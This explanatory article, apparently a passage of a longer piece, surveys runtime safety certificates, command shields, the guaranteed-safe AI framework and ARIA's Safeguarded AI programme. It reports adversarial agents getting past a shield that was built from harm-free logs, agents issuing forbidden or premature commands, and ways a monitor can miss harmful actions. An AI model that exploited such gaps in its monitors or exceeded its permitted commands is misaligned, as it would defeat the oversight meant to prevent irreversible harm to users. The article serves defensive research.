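The monitor would have let through 44% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover, which is the most dangerous error a switching rule can make. The method also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm. In a shopping task, where the simulator only had to compare the cart's total with a $50 budget, the system kept seven of eight carts within budget. Few tasks have such a simple measure of harm, and eight carts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

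### A certificate for any agent behind the interface

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate a limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. Their system describes the state with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the agent has permission to write". A fixed list called a *shield* gives the types of command the agent may use in each state. One of them, HALT, passes control to a person and ends the task.

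The certificate rests on these assumptions:

- Given the listed facts and the chosen command, the rest of the conversation does not affect what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a harmful state stays harmful.
- HALT is safe from every state that is not already harmful.
- A command has the same effect whichever agent issues it.
- Engineers know every result that each command could have, though not the probabilities.

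The system estimates the probabilities from logs of earlier tasks. It then works backwards from the end of the task. With k steps left, the risk in state s is

V_k(s) = max over permitted commands, and over probabilities q consistent with the logs, of Σ q(s′)·V_{k−1}(s′)

where V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. Because the calculation always picks the worst permitted command, the result holds for every agent that stays within the shield, including one that is trying to do harm. The shop could replace its language model without recalculating anything, as long as the commands, permissions and surroundings stayed the same.

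The amount of data limits how small the certified risk can be. For each pair of state and command, the estimated probabilities may be wrong by a total of

β = √((2/n)·ln((2^m − 2)·R/δ))

where n is the number of observations, m the number of possible results, R the number of pairs with uncertain results, and δ the accepted chance that the logs mislead. The calculation may move half of β to the worst result. Suppose the shop has 1,000 observations of a command that could either work or destroy the records, and it always worked. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the certificate must still allow for a 6.4% chance of destruction each time. With 100,000 observations, the figure is 0.64%.

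Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they could calculate the true risk. The certified upper limit on the risk was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 100 repetitions with new logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified limit.

They then built a simulated file system in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing a production file. The logs contained no harmful episodes. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact therefore certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent got past it every time. The robust shield blocked the harmful routes because it treated commands never seen in a given state as potentially harmful, and it forbade only 4.2% of state-command combinations.

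Seven agents, six of them based on small language models, ran 150 episodes each behind the robust shield. None did harm in any of the 1,050 episodes, whereas without the shield the share of harmful episodes ranged from zero for some agents to 84.7% for the worst. One agent's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, when the shield blocked its premature command, it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. Another always began with a forbidden command and never completed the task.

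The theorem also covers more capable agents, but only if its assumptions hold. Such agents may be better at finding ways to cause harm that the listed facts do not record. For instance, a shield that tracks whether the agent has deleted the old records would miss an agent that overwrote them with blanks. Baheri and Wei can test the logs for missing facts. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven cases, but they note that passing it does not prove the list complete.

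The method uses neither a barrier function nor a verified backup. V gives each state a number, but the shield enforces a list of permitted commands and does not keep a function non-negative. The only hand-over is to HALT, which is only assumed to be safe. That assumption is false whenever the shop is closed. Engineers could fix this by replacing HALT with the rollback script, adding the clock to the state, and permitting only commands after which the script can still meet the deadline. The result would be a Simplex architecture, and they would have to prove the script safe. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety designs to language-model agents as an open question.

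### Guaranteed-safe AI

Now suppose the owner asks a general AI system to run the whole business, including advertising, hiring and negotiating with suppliers. Each of the four needs becomes much harder to meet:

| Need | Moving the records | Running the business |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | A few facts about two servers and a clock | Also what customers, staff and suppliers know and intend |
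| Model of actions | The possible results of each command | How people and markets respond |
| Formal requirement | Two rules | "Do no harm", which nobody has fully formalised |
| Safe backup | A rollback script, until the shop reopens | Unclear, because contracts, promises and payments continue after the AI stops |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework for general-purpose AI agents with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

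Each component can be more or less rigorous. World models range from trained black-box simulators to models that humans have fully audited or derived from physical laws. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete formal account of what people want, which would be far harder to write than any formula discussed earlier.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the AI is running, so that the system could disable the AI if they appear. They point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has fewer requirements to meet and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

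Those weaker assumptions are essential because a backup that takes over when the model has failed cannot rely on the same model to show that it will work. On the wet road, the error in the car's model became apparent only during braking, when it was too late to avoid the obstacle. The backup's recoverable region must therefore allow for such errors before they become apparent.

### The dispute over closed domains

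Critics object that supporters stress the need for guarantees about general AI but offer evidence that they are feasible only from closed, well-understood domains. Ordinary conversation is not such a domain. To guarantee that an AI will not exploit people's psychology, developers would need a reliable model of human psychology and a formal definition of exploitation, and critics see no realistic way to produce either. They would find a working demonstration more convincing than further argument.

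Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty, so it doesn't have to predict what a customer will do as long as it covers everything the customer might do. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

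The last argument is the weakest. To carry out a plan, an AI has to predict how that plan will go, but a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, in a form that people can check. Allowing for every possible reaction can also make the verifier too restrictive. If the model allows any customer to respond to any email in any way, the verifier may have to forbid the AI from sending email at all.

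A model that usually predicts well is not enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planner can favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. If a model of the shop's suppliers overestimates the profit from one unusual contract, a system searching for the most profitable deal may pick that contract because of the error.

Supporters concede that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They think it is useful in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and software security, and expect many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage. They thus answer the charge that the method is useless, but largely accept the critics' point about general-purpose agents.

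In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also recommend proving narrower claims for physical systems. They argue that verifying large general-purpose models directly does not scale. In their design, such models help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans but do not directly control the machine. A Simplex architecture with a verified safe controller protects the system during operation.

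### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on similar ideas. Dalrymple launched the programme and originally directed it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan included using AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In May 2026, ARIA published a revised plan that focuses on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and on cybersecurity.

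ARIA cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, citing the speed of AI progress, though first-round projects will run to completion. The programme's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available turned out to be false. ARIA does not report that the physical projects failed, but the cancellation removes one likely source of the demonstrations that critics want.

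Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. If they succeed, proving that the shop's rollback script works as specified could take much less work. Engineers would still have to specify when it is safe to run the script, including what should happen to the 50 orders on the new server.
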